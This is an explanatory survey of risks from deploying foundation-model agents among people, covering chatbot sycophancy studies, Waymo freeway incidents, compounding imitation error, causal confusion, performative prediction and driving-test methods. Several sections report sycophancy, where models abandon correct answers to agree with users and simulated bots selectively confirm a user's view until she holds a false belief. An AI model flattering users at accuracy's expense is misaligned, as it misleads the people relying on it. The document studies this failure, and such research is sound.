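# Risks of deploying foundation-model agents among people and other agents: evidence from dialogue systems and autonomous driving

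## What foundation-model agents are and how interaction changes their task

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data, such as text or images, and then adapt to many tasks. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which act repeatedly in situations that their earlier actions helped create. Chatbots and driverless cars are two widely used examples. Developers train both largely on records of past writing or driving. A system that does well on those records can still do badly when it is deployed among people who react to what it does.

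A small arithmetic experiment in Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows how this happens in dialogue. The researchers asked language models to track two counters over several rounds and answer whether one of them passes a threshold. Each problem has one right answer. They then replayed the model's answer with and without an added line in which a user voices the opposite view. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often with the line than without it, and it dropped right answers more readily than wrong ones. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, mostly redid the calculation when a user pushed back, and most of those recalculations ended on the right answer.

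In the driving example, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic on a California freeway (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Officers use this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, to hold cars back from a hazard ahead. Overtaking a slow vehicle is often right on a freeway, and any large record of freeway driving will contain many good examples of it. But this vehicle was slow on purpose, and its driver was in effect telling everyone behind to stay back. The incident alone is not enough to show what went wrong in the software. Waymo cars had also repeatedly driven into construction zones, and on 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned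 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes dialogue and navigating neighbourhood streets as two settings in which foundation models inevitably have to deal with other agents. Chatbots and self-driving cars have both become much more widely used since then. Google's chief executive said that its Gemini chatbot app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities by October 2026 (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026).

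### The basic terms

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for an important but unfinished base on which others build particular systems through further training or instructions. Sharing a base saves a great deal of work, but every system built on it may inherit its defects. The paper adds that the effects of a specific system on specific users are easier to reason about than those of a foundation model, which could be used anywhere. This is a good reason to work through two cases rather than discuss such models in general.

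The vocabulary for agents is older and comes from research on sequential decision making. A policy is the rule, nowadays usually a trained model, by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Write *s* for the situation at a given step, *a* for the action and π for the policy. Leaving rewards aside, Yang and colleagues give the probability of a whole course of events τ as

p(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

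Here μ is the probability of the starting situation, T is the probability of a particular next situation after the action, and ∏ is the product over all steps. In a conversation, the situation is everything both sides have written so far, the action is the chatbot's reply, and T describes what the user writes next. On the road, T describes the behavior of surrounding drivers, cyclists and pedestrians as well as the physics of the car.

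The policy π appears at every step of the formula, so two policies released on the same street, or to the same user, will meet different situations because each helps produce them. A test on recorded data, which engineers call an open-loop test, removes this influence, because the log came from some other driver or speaker and nothing in it responds to the system's output. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares it to "stepping into a video replay", where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the system's output changes what happens next, so a sudden swerve affects the car alongside. Many tests fall somewhere between. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the user's line always takes the side opposite the model's answer, but the exchange ends after one more reply, so the loop is closed for only one step.

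Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a model and those it encounters in use. Some shift has outside causes, such as a road crew closing a lane or a news event changing what people ask about. Self-induced shift comes from the system's own actions or from people's reactions to them. If a chatbot makes a mistake in its second reply, that mistake is part of the transcript it uses to generate its third, and small errors can compound.

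### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict which word is likely to come next in a text, given the words so far. Because the text already contains the answer, training needs no human labels and can therefore use vast amounts of text. The resulting model can continue a conversation in the same sense that it can continue a recipe or a court judgment.

Turning the model into an assistant takes further training, which Yang and colleagues describe in stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on dialogue to get an initial policy. Human raters then rank outputs from that policy, and the developers train a separate preference model on the rankings. Finally, they adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error against a numerical reward, so that its replies score well under the preference model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement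 learning from human feedback.

The objective can formally cover a whole conversation. Yang and colleagues write it as the expected value of ∑ₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of the rewards for all the turns, with a factor γ below 1 that gives later turns less weight. But a rater who compares a few candidate replies to one prompt judges only one term of that sum. Even a sound judgement may leave out how the reply affects later turns, for instance whether pleasant agreement now encourages the user to build on a false belief. It also gives no information about situations deep in a conversation that no rater reached.

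The method can also be used to rate longer exchanges, but these are expensive to collect. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) found that openly published training recipes still consist mostly of single-turn data. Companies do not publish the recipes for their commercial chatbots, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to them.

Graf and colleagues also measured how much a long conversation history worsens a model's replies. They placed a request at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns on related topics, and another language model compared the reply with the same model's reply to the request alone. Every request was complete in itself, so if a model handled both settings equally well, its reply in the conversation should have won about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% of the comparisons and the later GPT-5.2 won 47.6%. Only one of the ten models,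 Qwen 3 8B, won more than half. Fine-tuning a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations raised its win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%, so a lack of such training data probably explains a good part of the gap. However, the same training lowered the model's scores for following instructions and for general knowledge. The test was open-loop, because the earlier turns were scripted and contained another model's replies. It therefore leaves out the harder case in which the history contains the model's own earlier replies.

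Training on single attempts can also make a model rigid. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to solve problems in one go as "effective solvers but poor revisers". On questions that such a model failed five times in a row, it repeated the same wrong answer in nearly 70% of cases. A model can have both this weakness and Haiku's, which seems like its opposite. In *Not One Belief* (2026), bare challenges from a user led models to drop correct answers, but neither a challenge nor a repeat of the question led them to fix wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6's recalculations show that language models don't have to behave this way. Still, correcting one fault in a model tends to make something else worse. For *FIGS* (2026), researchers instructed eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in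 all eight, but seven also became colder towards the user.

### How Waymo makes a driving system

The account below of Waymo's current system, the Waymo Foundation Model, is the company's own and comes mainly from its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*.

Waymo's car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A sensor fusion encoder combines their readings over time and identifies the objects in the scene. It also produces embeddings, which are numerical summaries used by later parts of the network. This path handles quick reactions. A second path runs in parallel and uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and responds in text. Waymo trained its VLM using Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data so that it could apply general knowledge to rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane past it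 may be physically clear, but the VLM can suggest that the car turn round or take another route. The design keeps both paths because Waymo's engineers consider VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive alone.

The two paths feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps and proposes trajectories for the car. Interaction affects the prediction because the driver in the next lane is also watching the Waymo. A forecast that assumes this driver ignores the car will be wrong just when the two are competing for the same gap.

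Models of this size do not fit in a vehicle. Waymo therefore trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller "student" models that keep most of the performance, a technique known as distillation. The car runs a student. (Other students run the company's simulator and an automated critic that grades the driving.)

A separate onboard validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo describes this layer as an AI-based system that itself uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Its protection is limited. Passing a patrol car during a traffic break may satisfy every check on speed and distance, and ruling it out requires understanding what the patrol car is doing. Waymo gives reading a police officer's hand signals as an example of what the VLM is for, so a traffic break seems close to the kind of scene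 the company had in mind.

A purely end-to-end design omits most of this structure. One network turns raw pixels into steering commands without producing a list of objects in between, so engineers do not have to decide beforehand which features of a street matter. Waymo accepts much of the argument for this approach. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, and it trains the system with learning signals that pass through the whole network. But Waymo, which has a stake in the dispute, objects to leaving out explicit objects and road elements, because other software can check them and because engineers have trouble finding out why a purely end-to-end network made a bad decision.

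Gemini now underlies both a chatbot with a billion users and part of a robotaxi. Bommasani and colleagues worried about this kind of common base because the systems built on it can inherit its defects. In the robotaxi, fine-tuning, distillation and the validation layer come between Gemini and the car's controls. They could remove an inherited defect or merely make it harder to see.

### Three problems

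An interaction effect is an outcome of an exchange between two or more parties that testing any one of them alone would not reveal. Haiku's lost answers are a clear example, because the first answer was right and the error appeared only after an ordinary remark from the user. Showing such an effect requires a comparison in which the other party is absent or silent, which Huang and Zhang created by deleting a line. Nobody can rerun the same stretch of freeway without the patrol car, so for driving this kind of comparison exists only in simulation.

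Failure under distribution shift is a drop in performance when the situations change. Construction zones are the obvious example in driving, though it can be hard to tell whether a car does badly there because its training data contain few traffic cones or because the scene would confuse any driver. Regulators can limit the problem for cars by restricting the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system may operate. The DMV did this when it removed freeways from Waymo's domain. A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary, and its users can bring up anything. Self-induced shift is harder to prepare for with both cars and chatbots. Developers cannot simply collect the right data in advance, because the situations do not exist until the system is in use. Waymo concedes that no amount of simulation, manual driving or supervised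 testing can replicate what its cars encounter when they are fully in charge.

The third problem is the evaluation gap, the difference between what a test measures and what matters in deployment. On a set of moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Across ten models, rankings under these two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. Two developers who tested carefully but worded the pushback differently could therefore disagree about which model is hardest to sway. A similar gap exists for cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that claim alongside California's finding that the company's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard". Both can be true, because an average over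 all of a fleet's miles does not show how its cars behave around roadworks.

### How the two cases differ

The most obvious difference between driving and dialogue is speed. A self-driving car has fractions of a second to react and cannot stop in its lane while it computes a decision. A chatbot usually has several seconds, enough to check a reply before sending it, and its user may take a day to answer. But a conversation can also go wrong gradually over weeks, without any single moment that someone would record as an incident.

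A car can harm people directly, including people who never chose to ride in one. A chatbot that only converses does harm through what a person goes on to believe or do, so the cause of the harm is much harder to establish. A collision cannot be undone, but a chatbot can often correct a wrong reply in a later one, if somebody notices the error before acting on it.

The difference in records between autonomous driving and chatbots may matter most for measuring risk. California's utilities regulator collects figures on driverless rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to report that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, and that nearly half the miles it now drives there are without a passenger. Waymo (2026) says it has also published safety data and methods covering 270 million autonomous miles.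 Analysts can use such data to calculate crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. Chatbot companies announce how many users they have, but the public has no comparable count of conversations or of how many went badly. A hundred reported harms among a billion users could therefore mean that a product is very safe or that people rarely report its harms.

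## Theory: how errors and feedback build up in interaction

Theory offers another way to judge risk when records of harm are limited, as they are for chatbots. A theorist models how a system and its surroundings affect each other and works out the consequences. The conclusions are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and deployed systems violate most of those assumptions in at least some situations.

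### Compounding error

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human behaviour. A driving model trained on human trips is one example, and a language model in its first stage of training is another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed why a policy that copies humans well can still go badly wrong once it acts on its own.

Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like those in its training records. Suppose too that it never recovers: one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later step is wrong as well. Let T be the number of steps (not the transition probability of the earlier formula). A first mistake at step t spoils that step and the T − t steps after it. When εT is small, the probability that the first mistake falls at any given step is close to ε, so the expected number of mistakes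 is

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, an open-loop test predicts εT = 0.1 mistakes per run, because it puts the policy back on the expert's path after every step. In use, the worst-case average is about 50 (48 without the approximation). In that case, roughly 90% of runs contain no mistakes and the other 10% contain about 500 each, so a developer who watches a handful of runs may well see nothing wrong. If the policy gets back on course within 10 steps of each mistake, the average drops to about 1.

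The general bound is T²ε, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do produce quadratic growth. It cites an example by Kääriäinen that resembles text generation. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must predict from its own previous output. With the figures above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 47 mistakes.

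Assuming that a driver cannot recover from a mistake is usually too pessimistic. A car that drifts towards the lane marking can steer back, and the drivers around it make room. But counting mistakes can also understate the risk, because a collision counts the same as signalling late.

Skilled drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover by steering away from it. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects those examples. Developers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy act, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labelled situations to the old data, retrain on everything and repeat. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

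The guarantee depends on a quantity *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. If the expert can repair any mistake within 10 steps, *u* is about 10 and the bound in the example is again about 1. If the expert can't repair a mistake, *u* can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

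DAgger also needs an available expert, who can correct the learner only after it has reached a bad situation. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, observe that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach. A simulator avoids the danger, but then the other drivers' reactions are simulated too. For a chatbot, a labeller can safely read a conversation that went wrong and write a better next reply, but it is less clear who counts as the expert two hundred messages into a conversation with someone in distress.

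### When errors do not compound

Quadratic growth can be avoided. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that training with the logarithmic loss can remove the penalty for long tasks, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises. This loss is higher the less probability the model gave to the expert's actual choice.

Their argument is about whole runs rather than single steps. With enough complete demonstrations, a new run is unlikely to depart from the expert's behaviour at any point, however long it is. If the total payoff of a run is bounded, one departure can reduce it by no more than that bound. In the example above, about 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, so if a ruined run loses one unit, the expected loss is below 0.1. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but it is stated for a given ε, and longer demonstrations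 tend to lower ε because they contain more steps to learn from. The result also requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the set of policies it chooses from is not too complex. If losses add up at every step, the total can still grow with T, but only in proportion to T.

Language models meet only some of the theorem's conditions. Developers train them with logarithmic loss on a finite vocabulary, but the theorem also assumes that the surroundings respond in use by the same rule as in the demonstrations, and people don't write to a chatbot as they write to each other. The theorem fits steering less well because steering is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that imitation errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. The instability comes from feedback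 between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. Better coverage in the expert's data can prevent it, and more complex policies may help.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a few key words in a long text are likely to go wrong, because most words follow almost automatically from their context. It disputes a cruder argument about compounding, which predicted that language models could never produce long correct outputs because every word has an independent chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.001, a text of 1,000 words is free of errors only 37% of the time. If only 50 of the words carry that chance and the rest are safe, the text is free of errors 95% of the time. Models also correct themselves partway through.

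Errors can also fail to be independent because earlier ones make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors in a model's record of its earlier turns and found that the more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Among models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, larger ones were no less susceptible.

### Causal confusion

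Giving an imitation learner more information can make it perform worse. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this footage can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it will brake only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A network trained on the same footage with the dashboard masked has to rely on seeing a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the error causal misidentification, though "causal confusion" is more common.

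An open-loop test cannot expose this error, because the light and the braking occur together in the test recordings, as they did in training. Such a test can even give the worse driver a better score. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and others, who trained two networks to drive in the video game GTA V. One network also received the car's recent path. It predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far as the other network, 145 against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in distance is more reliable.

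A car's recent path misleads a network in much the same way as the light does, because it shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure, a car learns that stationary cars stay stationary, and so never pulls away.

De Haan and colleagues use interventions to find which inputs the agent should rely on. They train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find the right subset by asking an expert about situations where the candidate subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act with different subsets and scoring the results. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need only the ability to choose the starting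 state, but they tested their method on two simple control tasks that are much simpler than street driving.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to a commercial robotaxi. De Haan and colleagues studied pure imitation, and in most of their tests they added the misleading clue themselves. Training in a simulator that penalises collisions would discourage a car from waiting for its own brake light to come on before braking. The problem persists in robotics, however. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It adds that each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and that some researchers blame feedback-driven distribution shift instead of causal confusion.

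### A model's own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that arises when the expert knew something the record leaves out. This error remains even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make chips. Half the people who ask this are British and want fried potatoes, and half are American and want crisps. In the training text, the person answering often knew which, perhaps from an earlier conversation. Say that such an informed writer begins with thick-cut potatoes 90% of the time for a British asker and 10% of the time for an American. Anyone who reads that opening should raise the probability that the asker is British from 0.5 to

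(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the model writes the opening itself, without any information about who is asking, it picks one of two equally likely openings at random. That choice carries no information about the asker, so the probability should stay at 0.5. But a network trained only to continue text processes the text in the same way whoever wrote it, so it continues as if the probability were 0.9. A second sentence with the same odds raises the probability to 0.99, although the user has typed nothing new.

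In causal inference terms, the model should treat its own reply as an intervention, do(reply), which leaves its estimate of the user's intent unchanged: P(intent | do(reply)) = P(intent). The user's next message is evidence of intent and should count in full. A driving policy could also mistake its own action for evidence. Suppose a human driver edges out at a junction because somebody waved, and the log records the movement but not the wave. A policy that copies such logs could edge out by chance and then continue as though somebody had waved.

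Ortega and colleagues illustrated the effect with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their model had learned from an expert who knew the best machine and usually chose it. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it found the right one in all three. With only six runs of 20 rounds each, these results are only an illustration.

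The remedy resembles DAgger in that an expert shows what they would have done at each point in the model's own run. In DAgger's setting, a learner that copies the expert exactly no longer needs these corrections, but Ortega and colleagues argue that when there is a hidden cause, the bias remains no matter how much recorded data the learner has or how well it fits that data. They left open how to remove the bias using recordings alone.

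Today's chatbots differ from this picture because developers mark which turns belong to the user and train the model further on its own replies. This gives the model some chance to learn that its own guesses are weak evidence. The effect is also small when the user's messages make the intent clear, and it should be largest when the model gives a long, confident answer to a vague request. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports a similar effect from planted errors, though a model that simply continued a pattern of mistakes would behave the same way.

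### Predictions that change the world

The surroundings discussed so far react by a fixed rule within a single run. Over months, a widely used system can also change the population it serves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. A bank charges more interest if it thinks an applicant is likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Other predictions are self-defeating. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), an app recommends a route as the fastest, and the route fills up with drivers who follow the advice.

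In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues let it depend on the model's parameters θ, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

PR(θ) = the expected loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. If repeated retraining converges, it produces a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own use produces. But a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk (PR).

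Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if left alone, and that a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50% is added to that chance. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining on the new data raises it to 74.8%, and with further retraining it settles at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. However, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A company that optimised a recommender for accuracy after release could in principle improve its accuracy in the same way, by making its users more predictable.

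Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge, and large neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. The theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is released, but people learn from experience. Drivers who discover that a robotaxi always yields may start cutting in front of it, and they will still remember this if the company restores last year's software. The size of such effects depends on the system's reach, which *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview of the field, calls "performative power". A chatbot with a billion users presumably has a lot of this power.

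### Formal models of belief spirals

Feedback can also build up between a chatbot and one user's beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot's agreement alone could lead a perfectly rational user to a false conclusion. Real cases of chatbot users with outlandish beliefs motivated the study, but the users in it are simulated.

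The simulated user starts at 50–50 between two hypotheses, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of them at random, in proportion to her current belief in each. The bot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When the bot is impartial, it reports one of them at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the view she just voiced, making up evidence if necessary. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis.

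Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she reaches the threshold once she has heard 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth. With an impartial bot, this happened in fewer than 1% of conversations. Making even 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate significantly, and at 100% it happened in half of conversations. If the early reports happen to mislead her, she expresses a mistaken opinion and the bot reinforces it, even though it isn't trying to persuade her. A bot that made things up at random, regardless of her views, did less damage at every setting.

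Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. At least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the falsehood in 64% of rounds, so a fully sycophantic but truthful bot can support a mistaken user that often, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. Warning the user helped more. An informed user, who estimated the bot's sycophancy during the conversation, still went wrong more often than with an impartial bot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious and she discounted it. A sycophantic bot was more dangerous to her when it told only the truth than when it could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

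Chandra and colleagues present the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which seems too strong. Their simulated user has no source but the bot and never gets bored, whereas real people talk to friends and doctors, and some are too stubborn to be moved by any evidence. On the other hand, many people want to hear that they are right, and the simulated user doesn't. The model therefore shows that a spiral can happen without irrationality, but not how common spirals are. Their rough figure of 50–70% for the sycophancy of leading models comes from earlier work, and it covers very different systems, as the contrast between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed.

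The simulated bot also has no beliefs of its own, so only its conversation partner's beliefs can drift. Ortega and colleagues' argument suggests how a chatbot's beliefs could drift too. If its earlier agreement stays in the transcript and it treats that agreement as evidence, each party's confidence can increase the other's.

### The frozen robot

A robot can also fail because its forecasts leave out its own effect on the people around it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots that must cross a crowd. A standard planner forecasts where each person will go and looks for a path through the gaps. As the crowd thickens, the planner rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

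Uncertainty about where each person will walk grows with time, until a robot can find no safe path through a crowd. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that perfect forecasts of individuals would not solve this problem. If two people are walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot, there is no gap between them, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed must go round. With enough people in the room, there is no way round either. People get through crowds because each expects the others to shift a little, and a gap opens only because somebody approaches it.

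Trautman considers it dangerous to assume instead that everyone will give way to the robot. His planner forecasts the robot's path jointly with everyone else's and gives low probability to any combination in which two paths come too close. If someone visibly fails to make room, the observations outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them. Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, the joint planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excess caution was also a hazard. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

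Merging into dense traffic poses the same problem, and Waymo's planner forecasts how other road users will behave around the car. Roads are easier than dining halls in some respects, because lanes and priority rules settle many conflicts in advance. But Trautman's robot had overhead cameras that tracked every pedestrian, while a car has only its own sensors. The planner also has to predict how far people will cooperate with a driverless vehicle, which old recordings of human drivers cannot show.

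### Is it all distribution shift?

Distribution shift explains many failures in deployment, though perhaps not most. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that developers presumably would not have released a system that misbehaved in training, so if it misbehaves in use, something about the situation has probably changed. Plaut cites networks that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from one hospital but worse in those from others, and a self-driving car that fatally hit a pedestrian partly because it could not recognise someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

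The claim becomes true by definition, though, if it is interpreted too broadly. No conversation or junction exactly matches one in the training data, so somebody can point to a difference after any failure. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify the relevant difference beforehand and predict that failures will become more common as it grows. They should also predict that training on the missing situations will help.

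The results above differ in how well they meet that standard. Compounding error meets it because, although the first mistake happens in familiar states, the error grows in unfamiliar ones, and DAgger's extra data reduce that growth. Causal confusion meets it only in part, because the network had already learned the wrong rule before anything shifted, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct it. The belief spiral does not need any shift. If human raters rewarded agreement during training, a chatbot that agrees in use is doing what it learned to do. The frozen robot could still be stuck even with a perfect forecast of every pedestrian.

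Plaut concedes much of this. He excludes faults that were already present in training but were too rare to notice, or that developers noticed and accepted. He also excludes harm that arises when agents that are each safe alone interact, and he offers distribution shift as one useful perspective among several. He proposes that a system should recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. In one of his group's tests, an agent had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because moving a small coin hardly changes the image. A patrol car holding back traffic may pose the same difficulty, since slow vehicles are common.

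## Testing driving models on recorded data and in simulation

If a car cannot recognise unfamiliar situations, its developers have to find the dangerous ones in advance. They look for these situations in recordings of human driving and in simulators. The same model can look excellent in one test and poor in another.

### How an open-loop driving test works

The simplest test needs only a log of human driving. At one moment in the log, the tester gives the model what the car had available: camera images, its current speed and an instruction such as "turn left". The model returns a trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The tester then measures how far these lie from where the human driver actually went:

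error = (1/N) × ∑ₜ ‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖

Here ŵₜ is the planned position at time t, wₜ is the human's position, and N is the number of positions compared. Many researchers run this test on nuScenes, a public dataset, and usually compare positions up to three seconds ahead. The test then moves to another moment in the log, with the car back on the human's path. Testers often add a collision rate, the share of plans that would overlap the recorded position of another road user.

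The human driver's path is rarely the only good one. A reasonable plan to change lanes a second later than the human did gets a large error. A plan that strays half a metre towards a cyclist gets the same error as one that strays as far towards an empty lane.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that a model can do well on nuScenes without camera data. They trained a small network on only the driving instruction and the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner that also received the car's motion, and 1.25 for a version of VAD without the motion data. Even a rule of continuing straight ahead at the current speed averaged 0.83. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes, and in those scenes the car's current motion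 predicts most of what comes next.

Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its error rose only to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect any objects. When they entered half the car's true speed, the error rose to 3.19 metres. They concluded that losing the cameras left planning largely unaffected. This is fair for distance error but less so for safety, because with blank images the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate of plans that hit a kerb rose from 2.47% to 3.71%.

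Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that open-loop and closed-loop scores could rank planners in opposite orders. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In closed loop, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds, and a collision can reduce its score to zero. A simple rule for following traffic, more than twenty years old, scored 76 out of 100 in closed loop but only 38 in open loop. A small network that received only the car's motion and the centreline of its route scored 86 in open loop and 50 in closed loop. The network's small errors accumulated until the car left the road. The rule sometimes put the car in a different lane from the human driver's, which lowered its open-loop score, but the car stayed safely in that lane. All the planners received the exact positions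 of other vehicles, so the experiment did not test how well they could have detected them.

### Partly and fully closed loops

Researchers have since looked for tests that keep real sensor data but score the driving itself. In the first version of *NAVSIM* (2024), the model still plans once from a recorded scene, but a simulator then moves the car along that plan for four seconds. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the score as

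score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC records whether the car avoided collisions that were its fault, and DAC records whether it stayed on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car kept enough time before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. The other terms are multiplied by NC and DAC, so a single at-fault collision can reduce the score to zero. Other road users follow the recording whatever the car does, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this version as an open-loop test with simulation-based metrics.

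NAVSIM scores are still a better guide to closed-loop driving than distance error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between distance error and closed-loop driving scores across seven methods. NAVSIM scores tended to rise with closed-loop scores, but some methods ranked differently on the two because some planners gain safety by making less progress.

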